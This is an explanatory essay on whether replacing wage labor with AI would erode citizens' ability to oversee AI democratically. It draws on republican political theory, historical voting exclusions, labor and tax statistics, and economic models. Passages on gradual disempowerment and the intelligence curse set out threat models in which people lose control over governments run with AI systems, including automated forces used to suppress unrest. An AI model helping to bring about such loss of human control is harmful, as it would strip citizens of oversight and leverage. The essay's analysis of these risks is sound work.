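# Whether losing labor income to AI would weaken citizens' capacity to oversee AI democratically

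## What the question is, and what citizens live on today

Democratic oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the power of citizens to find out what AI developers and governments do with AI, to judge it, and to make them change course. Most working-age citizens of rich democracies now live on labor income, which includes wages, salaries and self-employed earnings. If AI took over most paid work, they would live on payments from the state, payments from the owners of AI, or assets of their own. Political theorists and economists disagree about whether people in that position could still oversee AI. One difficulty is that citizens might depend for their income on the governments and companies they would have to check.

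The question is what would happen to public control over AI if most people stopped earning income from work. No country has yet lost labor income on that scale, and none may ever do so.

### What citizens need in order to oversee AI

Suppose a city's housing office starts using an AI system to decide who gets help with rent. To oversee it, residents have to learn that the office uses the system and how often it gets claims wrong. They have to form a judgment, which takes time and some contact with people who see the matter differently. They need to be able to speak and organize without fear, for example by complaining to a newspaper or joining a tenants' group that criticizes the office. They need a vote that officials count honestly. And if the city ignores them, they need some way to put pressure on it, such as voting out the mayor, suing, striking or refusing to pay.

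When a private company owns the AI, citizens have to oversee it indirectly because they do not elect the company's directors. They have to work through legislators, regulators and courts, or through employees and customers who can withhold something the company wants. Oversight requires all of these abilities. Residents are not overseeing the housing system if they know all about it but are afraid to speak, or if they protest every week to officials who can ignore them without consequence.

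### Independence and leverage

Those silent residents lack independence, and the protesters lack leverage. Independence means having a living that no one can take away because of how a person speaks, organizes or votes. Leverage is the power to hurt rulers or owners by refusing to work, pay taxes, fight or obey. Losing wages could damage either. Citizens without independence might no longer dare to act, or after some years might no longer care to, while citizens without leverage might act as freely as before but have no effect. The worry about independence comes from an old line of political thought, which holds that people who depend on others for their living cannot govern themselves. The worry about leverage is newer in its AI form, which is that governments may stop answering to people whose work and taxes they no longer need.

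Independence and leverage don't always go together. A pensioner whose payment is fixed by law has a good deal of independence but, with no job to walk out of, little leverage beyond the vote. A docker hired by the day has little independence, because the foreman can pass him over tomorrow for something he said today, but he has more leverage, because he and his workmates can close a port.

Workers have already used this kind of leverage on automation and AI. As the journalist Chris Dorrell recounts in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, striking American dockworkers demanded a total ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries in 2024. They did not get the ban, but they won protection against fully automated equipment. Hollywood screenwriters struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won a contract that stopped studios from treating AI-generated text as source material.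 Both groups could bargain for these terms without waiting for a law because their employers still needed them, and full automation would end that need.

Governments also depend on workers for tax revenue. According to Dorrell, taxes on employment supplied just over 67% of government revenue in the United States in 2024, and 46% in the United Kingdom. If employment collapsed, that revenue would disappear just as more people needed support, and governments would have to raise it from the owners of capital. Dorrell worries that governments would then become more responsive to a narrow group of companies.

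Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, describe how such a shift could reinforce itself. High inequality gives elites more influence and the public more cause for discontent, both of which weaken democratic institutions. Weakened institutions are then less able to reduce inequality. A sudden displacement of workers could speed up this cycle and leave a society with much wider income gaps and "a weakened voice for ordinary citizens". Their argument is mostly about inequality, so it leaves open how much of the damage would come from the loss of wages itself. A country could in principle replace lost wages with generous and equal payments, which would keep inequality low but still leave citizens with nothing to withhold.

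### Dependence on employers, on the state and on owners

Wage earners are dependent on others too. In republican theory, a tradition in political philosophy unrelated to the US Republican Party, the condition to avoid is called domination. People are dominated when someone can interfere in their choices at will, with little difficulty or penalty, even if that person never does. A tenant whose landlord can end the lease at a month's notice may hesitate to complain about the heating, even if the landlord has been kind so far.

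An employer who can dismiss staff at will has this sort of power. The main limit on it is the existence of other employers. A cook fired for going to a demonstration can look for another kitchen, and the restaurant has to find another cook. This protects workers well in a tight labor market and poorly in a town with one factory, and it would hardly protect cooks at all if AI did the cooking.

Dependence on the state works differently. A transfer is a payment that people receive without working for it in return, such as a public pension. There is usually only one state to apply to, so a recipient who falls out with the benefits office cannot go elsewhere. But the state acts under laws, and recipients can appeal to courts and vote. Their security depends heavily on how much discretion officials have. Officials can refuse, cut or stop a conditional benefit if the recipient fails a test of need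 or conduct, as when an unemployed claimant misses an appointment. A basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no means test or duty to work, so a nurse and a millionaire would receive the same sum. Bell and Korinek advise governments against making work a condition of social services if AI causes lasting unemployment. A work test makes little sense where there is no work, and it would give officials another ground for stopping someone's income.

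Citizens might instead depend on asset owners, for example if an AI company chose to pay every resident a yearly dividend from its profits. The payment could be large, but if the company's board could end it, recipients could neither leave for a competitor, as workers can, nor replace the people in charge, as voters can. Citizens would be in a better position if they owned shares outright, since a company normally can't cancel a shareholder's stake because of what that shareholder said. They would still rely on the state to enforce their ownership and on the shares keeping their value.

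### Jobs, wages and transfers in late 2026

Wages remain the main support of most American households, and the job market shows no sign of a general collapse. In November 2026 the unemployment rate was 4.0%, while payrolls shrank by 6,000, although forecasters had expected a gain of about 90,000. Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that unemployment fell only because people left the labor market. The workforce shrank by about 178,000 that month and by a million over the year. One economist called the report "awesomely strong", reasoning that nearly everyone who wants a job has one, and another called it "shockingly weak". The unemployment rate is a poor gauge of lost labor income because it excludes people who have given up looking for work but still need something to live on.

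*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that economists at the bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. In a country with roughly 160 million payroll jobs, that is little more than one job in a thousand over three and a half years. The count surely understates lost work because it leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people quit. But companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, which would inflate the count. Using its own model, Goldman estimated the net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries as of June. Meanwhile, construction jobs with exposure to data centers were 319,000 above their normal trend, though that work ends when the buildings are finished.

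The monthly number of job cuts attributed to AI has fluctuated rather than risen steadily. Employers cited AI for a record 38,579 announced cuts in May and only 1,265 in October, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, Goldman's analysts wrote in August that the effects were still "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", but by late October a memo from the bank said they were spreading to finance, telecoms and administrative services.

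The labor share, the part of a country's total income that goes to people for their work rather than to owners of capital, has moved further. If a bakery has $100 left after paying for flour and other supplies, and $53 of it goes to the people who work there, its labor share is 53%. The US labor share was also 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This measure covers businesses outside farming, which produce about three quarters of US output. On a Commerce Department measure of the whole economy, workers' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter. That puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*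 (2026).

Most of this decline came before the current generation of AI. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates its start to 2001, after decades in which the share stayed between 60% and 65% (EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026)). Scheid (2026) puts the average at 62.4% in the 1980s and 55.5% since the start of 2020, and attributes the latest drop partly to AI. The news site GDN Online names weaker unions and the move of factory work abroad as older causes, and automation as a more recent one. Pay can rise while the labor share falls. Real hourly compensation, which includes benefits, rose 1.0% in the year to the third quarter, but the labor share still reached its record low because output grew faster than the total paid for work. Wages alone have done worse, according to Rainey, rising 3% in the year to November while prices rose 3.7%.

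Transfers already make up a good part of what households live on. In the United States, they rose from 8% of all personal income in 1970 to 18%, or $3.8 trillion, in 2022, according to EIG's *Transfers, deficits, and your community*. The September 2026 figure in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Current Transfer Receipts* (2026) is over $5.2 trillion a year. *Personal Income and Outlays, June 2026* (2026), an official release, shows that households saved $646.1 billion, or 2.7% of their disposable income. That puts disposable income at about $24 trillion and transfers at a little over a fifth of it. This share is not directly comparable to the 18%, because disposable income is measured after tax and is therefore smaller than personal income. The American total also includes health programs such as Medicare, which pay for treatment and cannot cover the rent. In France, cash benefits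 alone are about a third of disposable income, according to national accounts from recent years, and most of that is pensions.

Within these averages, the poorer half of American households relies far more on transfers than the richer half. Equitable Growth's *Personal Income in the United States nudges up in May* (2026) estimates that incomes below the median fell fastest when transfers declined in the first part of 2026, assuming that the distribution of income has not changed since 2024. Many of these people already depend on public payments, regardless of AI.

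### How far the loss of wages could go

Goldman projects that AI could displace one in 11 workers, and expects companies to delay most of the layoffs until a recession, as they have with earlier automation (Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Even if none of those workers found another job, ten in 11 would still be earning, so the forecast is far short of a world without wages.

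The more drastic prospect comes from models of full automation. Dorrell summarizes one by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. If automation is slow enough, some work always remains for people and wages can rise forever. If there is a limit to how complex a task humans can perform, and machines reach it, wages collapse. They can also collapse earlier if automation displaces workers faster than new investment creates demand for them elsewhere. The economist Daniel Susskind doubts that societies would hand over every task, since people may prefer a human teacher or artist and may feel a moral duty to keep humans involved in medicine and politics. Such preferences could preserve some jobs, but they seem unlikely to support a whole workforce.

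Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The pooled answers gave a 10% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people by 2037, and a 50% chance by 2116. Many forecasters since then expect full automation in the 2030s or 2040s.

Legislators have barely begun to discuss what people would live on if they lost their labor income to AI. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) searched about 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026 for talk of AI and work, and used a language model to sort the responses that speakers proposed. Support for adoption and investment made up 55.2% of the mentions, regulation and restriction 21.8%, and training 20.6%. Compensation, which includes unemployment insurance, shorter working hours and basic income, made up 2.3%. Speeches are a loose guide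 to what governments will do, and most parties may see no need to plan payments for a loss that has not occurred. But with so little discussion, the terms on which people would receive such payments, including who could stop them and why, are still almost entirely undecided.

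## The view that people who depend on others for a living cannot govern themselves

Republican writers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries believed that whoever could cut off a man's living could also direct his politics. Many of them concluded that people without property should not vote, and British and American lawmakers long agreed. Few people would defend that rule today, but the reasoning behind it is the oldest basis for worrying about a population that lives on payments from others, and parts of that reasoning don't depend on who can vote.

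### The argument and its premises

In 1656 the English political theorist James Harrington argued that people follow a learned man by choice but a rich man out of need, since "he who wants [lacks] bread is his servant that will feed him." Harrington added that anyone who feeds a whole people has them under his rule.

The jurist William Blackstone applied this reasoning to elections in his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765). He wrote that the property requirement for voters was meant to exclude people "esteemed to have no will of their own", who would be tempted to hand over their votes under pressure and so give a rich or cunning man too large a share in elections. Americans often cited this explanation, according to *Property and Suffrage in the Early American Republic* (Steinfeld, 1989). John Adams agreed with it in a letter of May 1776 to James Sullivan, who wanted to widen the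 vote in Massachusetts. Adams wrote that men without property "talk and vote as they are directed by some man of property".

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Whoever controls a person's living can control that person's will.
2. People whose will is under someone else's control vote as that person wishes.
3. So a dependent person's vote is really an extra vote for whoever supports them, who is usually rich.

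Dependence justifies a property qualification only if taking away dependents' votes is the right remedy. Blackstone objected to the influence others had over poor voters rather than to their poverty. He wrote that if every man were likely to vote freely, every member of the community, "however poor", should have a vote.

Colonial Americans had seen this sort of influence. Steinfeld cites seventeenth-century Springfield, Massachusetts, where nearly half the adult men depended on one landowner, John Pynchon, and were unlikely to oppose him in town meeting. When the Mohawk District of New York elected five constables in 1773, only 14 of at least 400 eligible men voted. All 14 chose the same five candidates, and all 14 had close ties to the area's chief landowner, who owned the county's jail, courthouse and Anglican church. These men met the qualification for voting, which suggests that it was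 a poor test of independence.

Immanuel Kant stated the idea more generally in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). He separated active citizens, who vote, from passive citizens, who have the protection of the law but no vote. His passive citizens included apprentices, domestic servants, all women, and in general anyone who lives by arrangements that another person makes. A woodcutter hired to work in someone's yard is passive because he has a master, while a carpenter who sells finished goods to the public is active because he has none, though he also lives by his labor.

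Kant made an exception for people who depend on the state, so a civil servant could vote but a household servant could not. But delegates to Delaware's constitutional convention of 1831 barred soldiers stationed in the state from voting, partly because they thought men in federal service would want to please the President. Kant's exception makes sense if officials simply apply general laws, while Delaware's rule makes more sense if the head of the government can reward and punish the people on its payroll.

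### Property tests and pauper exclusions

By the middle of the eighteenth century, every American colony but one had a property test for voting. The tests resembled the English ones, but *The Social Conditions of Freedom* (Foner and Taylor, 2020) reports that two-thirds of free men in the colonies owned enough to qualify, compared with about a quarter of men in England. People in England associated wage work with servility, and popular ballads presented highwaymen and even beggars as freer than wage workers.

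After the Revolution, American artisans demanded the vote, arguing that all men are by nature free and independent. Steinfeld argues that most of them still believed only property made a man truly independent. Many states got around the contradiction by giving wage earners the vote and denying it to paupers, meaning people on poor relief. New Hampshire barred paupers from voting in 1792, and South Carolina, Maine, Massachusetts, Virginia, Delaware, Rhode Island and New Jersey followed between 1810 and 1844. By the end of the century, fourteen states excluded either paupers in general or the inmates of poorhouses, and all of them still did in 1934. Some states, including Vermont and Kentucky, let white men vote without any such rule.

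Steinfeld argues that these exclusions were new and served a purpose. The colonies had denied the vote to everyone without property, including laborers and beggars, so no one had to explain why a laborer was freer than a beggar. Once states gave laborers the vote, they needed a reason that did not also apply to beggars. Wage earners came to count as independent largely by contrast with paupers.

Reformers argued against Virginia's property rule for voting at the state's convention of 1829–30. The state still required voters to own 25 acres with a small house, or 50 acres of unsettled land. Defenders of the rule said that landlords controlled their tenants' votes because they could seize a tenant's goods for unpaid rent. One reformer replied that creditors could put similar pressure on landowners, at least half of whom were in debt, so few men would qualify to vote if economic pressure disqualified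 them. The reformers proposed that the test should instead be whether a man had the legal right to manage his own affairs.

Wage earners passed this test because they could quit, but paupers failed it because the town that supported them had a legal right to their labor. The highest court in Massachusetts confirmed that right in 1833. Some towns auctioned off their poor, along with the right to their labor, to whoever would keep them for the lowest fee. In 1877, Pennsylvania's supreme court ruled that former paupers who worked in a poorhouse for small wages could vote, but those who worked there for room and board could not.

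The line between paupers and laborers was hard to maintain in a slump. In 1877, after thousands had lost their jobs over several years, the Massachusetts legislature nearly passed a bill to take the vote from anyone who had received relief in the previous year. A lawyer, Charles T. Russell Jr., objected that legislators could just as well redefine a pauper as anyone worth less than $200, which would bring back the property test. The court sided with him in 1878 and held that a man was a pauper only while he was on relief, so a laborer who lost his vote when he was out of work could regain it once he was working again.

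The belief that wages make a citizen independent is only about two centuries old and came out of a political compromise. It depended on workers having something to sell that others needed, which people at the time called property in one's own labor. If AI could do the work better and more cheaply, that property and the right to quit would be worth little, and much of the population would be paupers by the standards of 1833.

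The comparison with paupers is limited because they had to follow orders as well as depend on relief, whereas nobody owns a modern pensioner's labor. A benefit with a work test keeps some of that control over labor, but a basic income would not. A broader reason that Maine's judges gave in 1831 still carries over. They thought that people under the care of others necessarily feel unable to express their opinions with any independence, which could be true of anyone whose support someone else can stop.

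### Wage work as another kind of dependence

Some people denied from the start that wages made anyone independent. At the Massachusetts convention of 1820, Josiah Quincy, who was defending a property test for voting, predicted that factory hands would be "dead votes, counted by the head, by their employer", as many as 800 from a single factory. Radical workers had an equally low opinion of the factory, but they wanted to change it and keep the vote. In 1828 William Heighton, a Philadelphia shoemaker who had just founded a workers' party, told a group of laborers that the wage system consigned them to "eternal toil and never-ending slavery", according to *'An Iron Chain of Bondage'*, an article on the period's labor movement.

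The Knights of Labor, the largest workers' organization in nineteenth-century America, turned this complaint into a national program. In *From Slavery to the Cooperative Commonwealth*, Gourevitch (2015) calls the Knights and their predecessors labor republicans. They saw "an inevitable and irresistible conflict" between wage labor and republican government, because they believed that people who spend their working lives under someone else's will are not independent citizens. They proposed cooperative ownership, in which workers would own and manage a farm or factory together. The Knights founded roughly 500 producer cooperatives and thousands of consumer cooperatives.

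*Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market* (Bryan, 2022) restates and examines Gourevitch's answer to the objection that workers, unlike slaves, can leave for another employer. Gourevitch argues that although no worker has to serve a particular employer, workers have no reasonable alternative to serving some employer, so in the labor republicans' phrase they "assent but they do not consent". They own no land, machines or other productive property, and they cannot steal or count on charity to live. Some may become owners, but not all can.

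Philosophers such as Philip Pettit and Frank Lovett hold that in a properly competitive market no employer can impose his will, since workers can easily leave. Others would add a basic income to make leaving easier still, an idea that Gourevitch's *Labor Republicanism and the Transformation of Work* (2013) criticizes as too weak. Bryan agrees with Gourevitch, but for a different reason. He argues that even people with reasonable alternatives to a job can remain dependent if they need the cooperation or permission of others to do any productive work. If he is right, people with a comfortable income would still be dependent after AI had taken over most jobs if a few companies decided who could use the AI systems that did the work.

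In the labor republicans' view, citizens who lost their wages would exchange one kind of dependence for another, and whether they ended up worse off would depend on how the new payer compared with the old employer. Gourevitch describes how badly employers treated sugar workers in southern Louisiana in 1887. The workers were mostly black, and many worked for their former slave masters. They earned 50 cents a day in pasteboard tickets that only the overpriced plantation stores would accept. When the planters refused to raise wages and pay in money, thousands of workers struck. The state militia broke the strike and forced strikers into the town of Thibodaux, where white vigilantes killed people for three days. There was never a credible official count of the dead. A guaranteed cash income would have freed these workers from the tickets and the stores but not protected them from the vigilantes.

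### What survives the secret ballot and universal suffrage

The secret ballot weakens the second premise. Landlords who cannot see a tenant's vote cannot punish it, so more of the poor can vote freely, as Blackstone required. But Steinfeld notes that many artisans in late colonial New York City voted as their patrons wished even when the ballot was secret, because it was hard to hide their political preferences. Someone who pays a whole community also does not need to know how each person voted. A company that paid every resident of a town a dividend could threaten to stop if the town elected a hostile council, and it would need only the published result to carry out the threat.

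The first premise still holds almost entirely, because so much of democratic life happens in public. A tenant on housing benefit can vote against the mayor without anyone knowing, but officials will know if she leads a march on the housing office or testifies at a hearing about its AI system. If they can stop her payments at their discretion, she has a reason not to do either.

The history of universal suffrage bears on the third step. In *Note to His Speech on the Right of Suffrage* (1821), Madison expected that most Americans would eventually own no land and that a growing number would depend on wealthy capitalists. He feared this dependence, but he wrote more about his fear that a majority without property would use its votes against the owners. It is hard to hold both fears about the same people, because workers who vote as their employers direct will not vote to take their employers'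 property. Despite both fears, Madison concluded that ordinary citizens had to have a say in the laws that bound them. Electorates full of wage earners later supported income taxes, factory laws and public pensions over the objections of many employers, which is strong evidence against the blunt form of the second premise.

Universal suffrage also gives people who live on public payments some power over the government that pays them. Together they can vote it out, which Pynchon's tenants could never do to Pynchon, though each of them still has to deal with the benefits office alone.

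### Dependence and character

Fear is only part of the classical case. In *Notes on the State of Virginia* (1785), which Foner and Taylor quote, Thomas Jefferson wrote that dependence "begets subservience and venality, suffocates the germ of virtue" and makes people useful tools for the ambitious. On this view, people who depend on a landlord for long enough stop having opinions that differ from his. A secret ballot or a payment that no one can stop lets frightened voters act on their own judgment, but it would not make servile voters independent.

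Adams made both claims. He told Sullivan that men without property were too dependent to have a will of their own and knew too little about public affairs to judge them well. Claims about inner fitness became more common in the nineteenth century. Cogan's *The Look Within* (1997) traces how Americans stopped judging political capacity by outward things such as land and began judging it by qualities such as intelligence. The change helped white men without property get the vote, but it also provided new reasons to deny it to women and black people. One Massachusetts writer of the 1850s treated poverty as proof of bad character, arguing that a man who could not support himself by his labor lacked the mental and moral qualifications for political power.

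The historical cases point in different directions. A historian whom Steinfeld quotes says that neither Pynchon nor the men who depended on him found their relationship demeaning, which is roughly what one would expect if long dependence dulls the wish for anything else. But the Louisiana sugar workers were about as dependent as free workers could be, and they organized, in some places secretly, and struck in the face of armed troops. If dependence always made people servile, they should have been among the last people in the country to do so. Pynchon gave his dependents protection in return for their loyalty, while the planters offered very little. A generous payer may therefore do more harm to civic character than a cruel one, though two cases can't establish this.

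### Excluding dependents or ending dependence

Lawmakers used this argument to keep women, servants, tenants, laborers and paupers from voting. It also overstated the independence of the men who qualified. Foner and Taylor point out that the independence of a farmer or artisan often rested on the work of a wife, servants or slaves who had none. Denying people the vote because they were dependent also made them more dependent, since a person without a vote has one less way to resist a landlord or an overseer of the poor.

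Yet the premises do not favor exclusion, since a state whose dependents cannot vote freely can either take away their votes or end their dependence. Adams wanted to keep the property test, but he also accepted Harrington's maxim that power always follows property, and concluded that governments should make land easy for everyone to acquire. He reasoned that if ordinary people owned most of the land, they would have most of the power and look after their own liberty. Noah Webster thought that republican liberty required "a general and tolerably equal distribution of landed property", according to *Property*, an introduction to a collection of founding-era documents. Radical artisans in revolutionary Pennsylvania wanted a legal limit on how much any one person could own. The Knights' cooperatives applied the same remedy to industry, and Pettit argues for a recent version of it in his republican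 case for a basic income.

These remedies differ in how securely people would hold what they received, and if the first premise is right, that security matters more than the amount. Farmers who owned forty acres outright kept them whoever won the next election, but a legislature or company board might be able to stop a yearly payment, even one worth more than the farm.

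## The view that governments stop listening to people they do not need

People who live on a yearly payment from the state need legislators to keep renewing it. According to the leverage argument, ordinary people came to be served by governments largely because governments needed their work, taxes and military service, and AI could end that need, leaving legislators little reason to renew the payment. If so, citizens could lose their influence even if no official threatened to stop a payment because of how someone voted.

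### How rulers came to need the public

Modern states came to rely on huge numbers of people to run factories and offices, pay taxes and fill armies. Those people could do a lot of damage by refusing, and rulers often chose to concede votes, schools and pensions rather than live with the refusal.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) takes much of this history from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more inclusive and responsive because they relied on their citizens. Needing skilled workers gave states a reason to build schools, and needing motivated soldiers gave them a reason to extend political rights. Even routine work such as collecting taxes is practical only if most people comply without police having to force them. Dictators also need people, at least to staff the secret police. Kulveit and colleagues think investment in education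 under authoritarian rule helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies two generations later.

Fear of disorder explains some of the same reforms. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho argues that European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to prevent riots as well as strikes, and that advanced economies built welfare states to avoid socialist revolution. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite on schooling, traces many public school systems to rulers who were frightened by violent unrest and wanted obedient subjects.

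People whose labor nobody needs cannot strike effectively, but they can still riot. If governments made concessions mainly because they feared revolt, mass unemployment would not remove their reason to listen, and might even strengthen it. The leverage argument therefore also depends on the claim that AI would protect rulers from revolt.

### What AI would change

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit from implicit control over governments and markets. Citizens use explicit control when they vote, boycott a company or go on strike. Implicit control exists because nothing gets done without people. Shops have a steady supply of coffee without anyone voting for it because customers earn money from useful work, and farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn some too. Likewise, a government hesitates to order police to attack a crowd if the officers might have relatives in it. People easily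 overlook how much depends on this kind of control because no society has ever been without it.

Kulveit and colleagues call the slow loss of both kinds "gradual disempowerment" and think it could be permanent. It can happen without anyone planning it or any AI system rebelling. Companies replace staff with AI because competitors do, and governments automate their offices and armies because rival states do. In the milder version, people are prosperous and safe and still hold elections, but politicians rely on AI systems to advise them, draft laws and carry them out, and voters can no longer follow or change much of what the government does. In the extreme version, people cannot afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them.

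Governments today rely on soldiers and police to suppress revolts, so they cannot antagonize these forces too much, and individual officers can refuse an order. A government with autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would worry less about either constraint. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator who builds a force of totally loyal drones and robots to suppress uprisings. Automated surveillance is already in use. Carvalho cites research which found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that the purchases quelled it.

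Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine state the argument more bluntly in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They write that states and companies care about ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can affect who stays in power, through votes or threats to a regime. Governments build schools, roads and reliable courts because productive citizens pay more tax. Technology companies offer free meals and laundry because a good engineer could leave for a competitor. If AI does the work, spending on people no longer brings a return, and governments and companies put their money into AI instead. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their people. They expect it to be worse than the resource curse because oil states have some reason to develop other industries, since oil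 runs out, and still need people to run the army and the ministries.

People who hold this view do not expect a lasting preference for human teachers to save teachers' jobs. A government that gains nothing from educated citizens has little reason to pay for schools, and citizens who want human teachers may not have the money to hire them.

Carvalho compares the owners of advanced AI with feudal lords. A lord exploited his peasants but needed them to grow his food, and he needed a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith to run the estate. Owners whose robots did all this would need nobody, and Carvalho fears they would have no reason to support a basic income. He presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but disastrous outcome.

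These accounts are based on incentives, which do not fully determine what governments do. Governments spend heavily on people who will never work again, such as the very old, out of some mixture of law, habit, sympathy and fear of voters. The claim that rulers would abandon people as soon as they stopped being useful is therefore too strong. Kulveit and colleagues also make a more modest claim that is easier to defend, which is that governments would lose less by taking rights away.

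### What a strike would cost

An example with invented numbers shows how strikes could become less damaging as AI replaces labor. Suppose an economy's output is 100, and a strike reduces what labor produces in proportion to the number of workers who join. If labor produces 60 of the 100, a strike by a quarter of all workers reduces output by 15. If AI takes over most production and labor produces only 5, the same strike reduces output by 1.25, a twelfth as much.

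Workers could lose this leverage without becoming poorer, so good pay is weak evidence that they still have it. Suppose AI raised total output from 100 to 1,200 while labor still produced 60. Workers could earn as much as before, and a strike by a quarter of them would still reduce output by 15, but that would be 1.25% of the total instead of 15%. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in twelve industrialized economies, a new technology that reduced the labor share would raise wages. It warns that the change could still threaten the stability of democratic governments if workers owned little of the capital.

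The proportional rule is crude. Economists often use a formula in which labor and capital depend on each other, so each further worker who leaves reduces output by more than the last. In its standard form, called Cobb-Douglas, output is proportional to labor raised to the power of the labor share, if capital stays the same. The table shows the loss under both rules, starting from an output of 100.

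| Who refuses to work | Labor share 60%, proportional rule | Labor share 60%, Cobb-Douglas | Labor share 5%, proportional rule | Labor share 5%, Cobb-Douglas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of workers | 15 | 15.9 | 1.25 | 1.4 |
| 99% of workers | 59.4 | 93.7 | 4.95 | 20.6 |

The choice of rule hardly matters for an ordinary strike, but it matters a great deal for a nearly universal one because the formula assumes that production needs at least some people. Under that assumption, a general strike would still hurt a highly automated economy, although organizers would need almost everyone to join.

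### The few jobs that machines cannot do

Both rules treat workers as interchangeable, but some jobs matter far more than their pay suggests. Suppose that labor earns 5 out of an economy's output of 100, and that 1 of the 5 goes to electricians without whom half the economy would shut down. A strike by all the electricians would reduce output by 50 until someone found a way to replace them, whereas the proportional rule predicts a loss of 1.

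Automation can create such groups. *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), by the economists Autor and Thompson, compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks over about four decades of computerization. Software took over the accounting clerks' simpler tasks, such as filing and arithmetic, and left the difficult ones. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%. For inventory clerks, machines took over the tracking and pricing that had required training, which left counting and stocking. Their wages fell by 13% and their employment grew by 175%, since many more people could now do the job. An employer would have more trouble replacing a striking accounting clerk than a striking inventory clerk, but there are now fewer accounting clerks to strike.

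AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) argues that such bottlenecks could make automation good for workers if AI vastly outperforms them. As AI does everything else more cheaply, a company would pay more for the one step it still cannot automate.

It is less clear that the public would benefit. The electricians could demand that the government open its AI systems to inspection, or they could demand only more money for themselves. A government can buy off, replace or prosecute a few thousand people much more easily than several million. The owners would also have a strong reason to automate the electricians' work next. Jobs like these might preserve some leverage for years, but only for a small group whose interests might differ from everyone else's.

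### Whose taxes the government would need

Taxes give citizens leverage much as work does, because a government funded by taxes on wages loses money when people stop earning or hide their earnings. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood work out how governments could raise money if machines did essentially all valuable work. Although they don't study political power, their results also suggest whom a government would depend on.

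Governments now rely mainly on taxes on labor income, with consumption taxes in a supporting role. In what Korinek and Lockwood call Stage 1, labor earns less and less of the total, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Under their assumptions, the most that a labor tax can raise, as a share of output, is

s / (1 + εs)

where s is the labor share and ε (epsilon) measures how strongly people cut their hours when a tax reduces their take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, a labor share of 60% allows a maximum of about 46% of output, and a labor share of 5% allows less than 5%. American taxes come to about 25% of GDP. With the same value of ε, labor taxes alone could not raise that much once the labor share fell below about 29%, and even at that point the tax rate would have to be nearly 88%.

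Consumption taxes would then become the main source of revenue. Korinek and Lockwood favor these taxes because owners of capital would pay them when they spend, but would not be discouraged from saving. They calculate that a tax of about 37.5%, added to prices, could replace all current American taxes.

Much of the government's dependence on shoppers' taxes would be circular. At a rate of 37.5%, a woman who lives on a basic income of $1,000 a month and spends all of it would return about $273 to the government as tax. The government could get the same result by paying her $727 and not taxing her. She adds nothing to its net revenue, so she can't put much pressure on it by refusing to spend. The government's net revenue has to come from people with income of their own, who would mostly be owners.

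In Stage 2, AI systems also use a growing share of what they produce for purposes other than human consumption, such as building more data centers. A consumption tax would miss that output, so the government has to tax AI capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree, since taking too much now leaves less to take later. In the simplest version of their model, the best tax rate depends only on how impatient people are to consume and comes to about 4% a year. This tax funds all human consumption, and the public pays none of it.

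Their model includes a planner who sets the tax to make people as well off as possible. Advocates of the leverage argument doubt that a government would do this, because they see no reason for it to keep collecting taxes to support people who can no longer help or harm it. The model shows that a willing government could afford to support everyone, but it can't show that the government would be willing.

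Carvalho expects that a government short of income tax revenue would have to make a deal with AI companies, and that the companies would gain power over how it spends the money. He also describes how rich families might escape nearly all tax. A family that owns a car factory today pays tax on its profits, its workers' wages and what it buys. If it converted the factory to make robots that cooked, cleaned and grew food on its own land, there would be hardly any transactions left to tax. Governments outside the United States would have even more trouble collecting tax, since many of the companies they needed to tax would be American and could shift their profits elsewhere.

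Drago and Laine propose tracking where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's, and they say the curse will be taking hold when other countries' revenues start to look like this. But Norway is a healthy democracy, so this test would show that a government depended less on its citizens' taxes, not that it had stopped listening to them.

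### Citizens as contributors or claimants

Autor and Thompson argue that democracy draws part of its legitimacy from the belief that voters both contribute to the economy and benefit from it. American politicians already treat working-age adults without jobs as less deserving and attach punitive restrictions to their benefits, while they see workers as contributors who are entitled to something in return. If AI ended the need for labor, most citizens would look to one another like "claimants" rather than "gainful contributors", and Autor and Thompson fear that democracy might not survive for long under those conditions. They think a crisis could come while many people still had jobs, if labor's share of income fell steeply over a decade or two.

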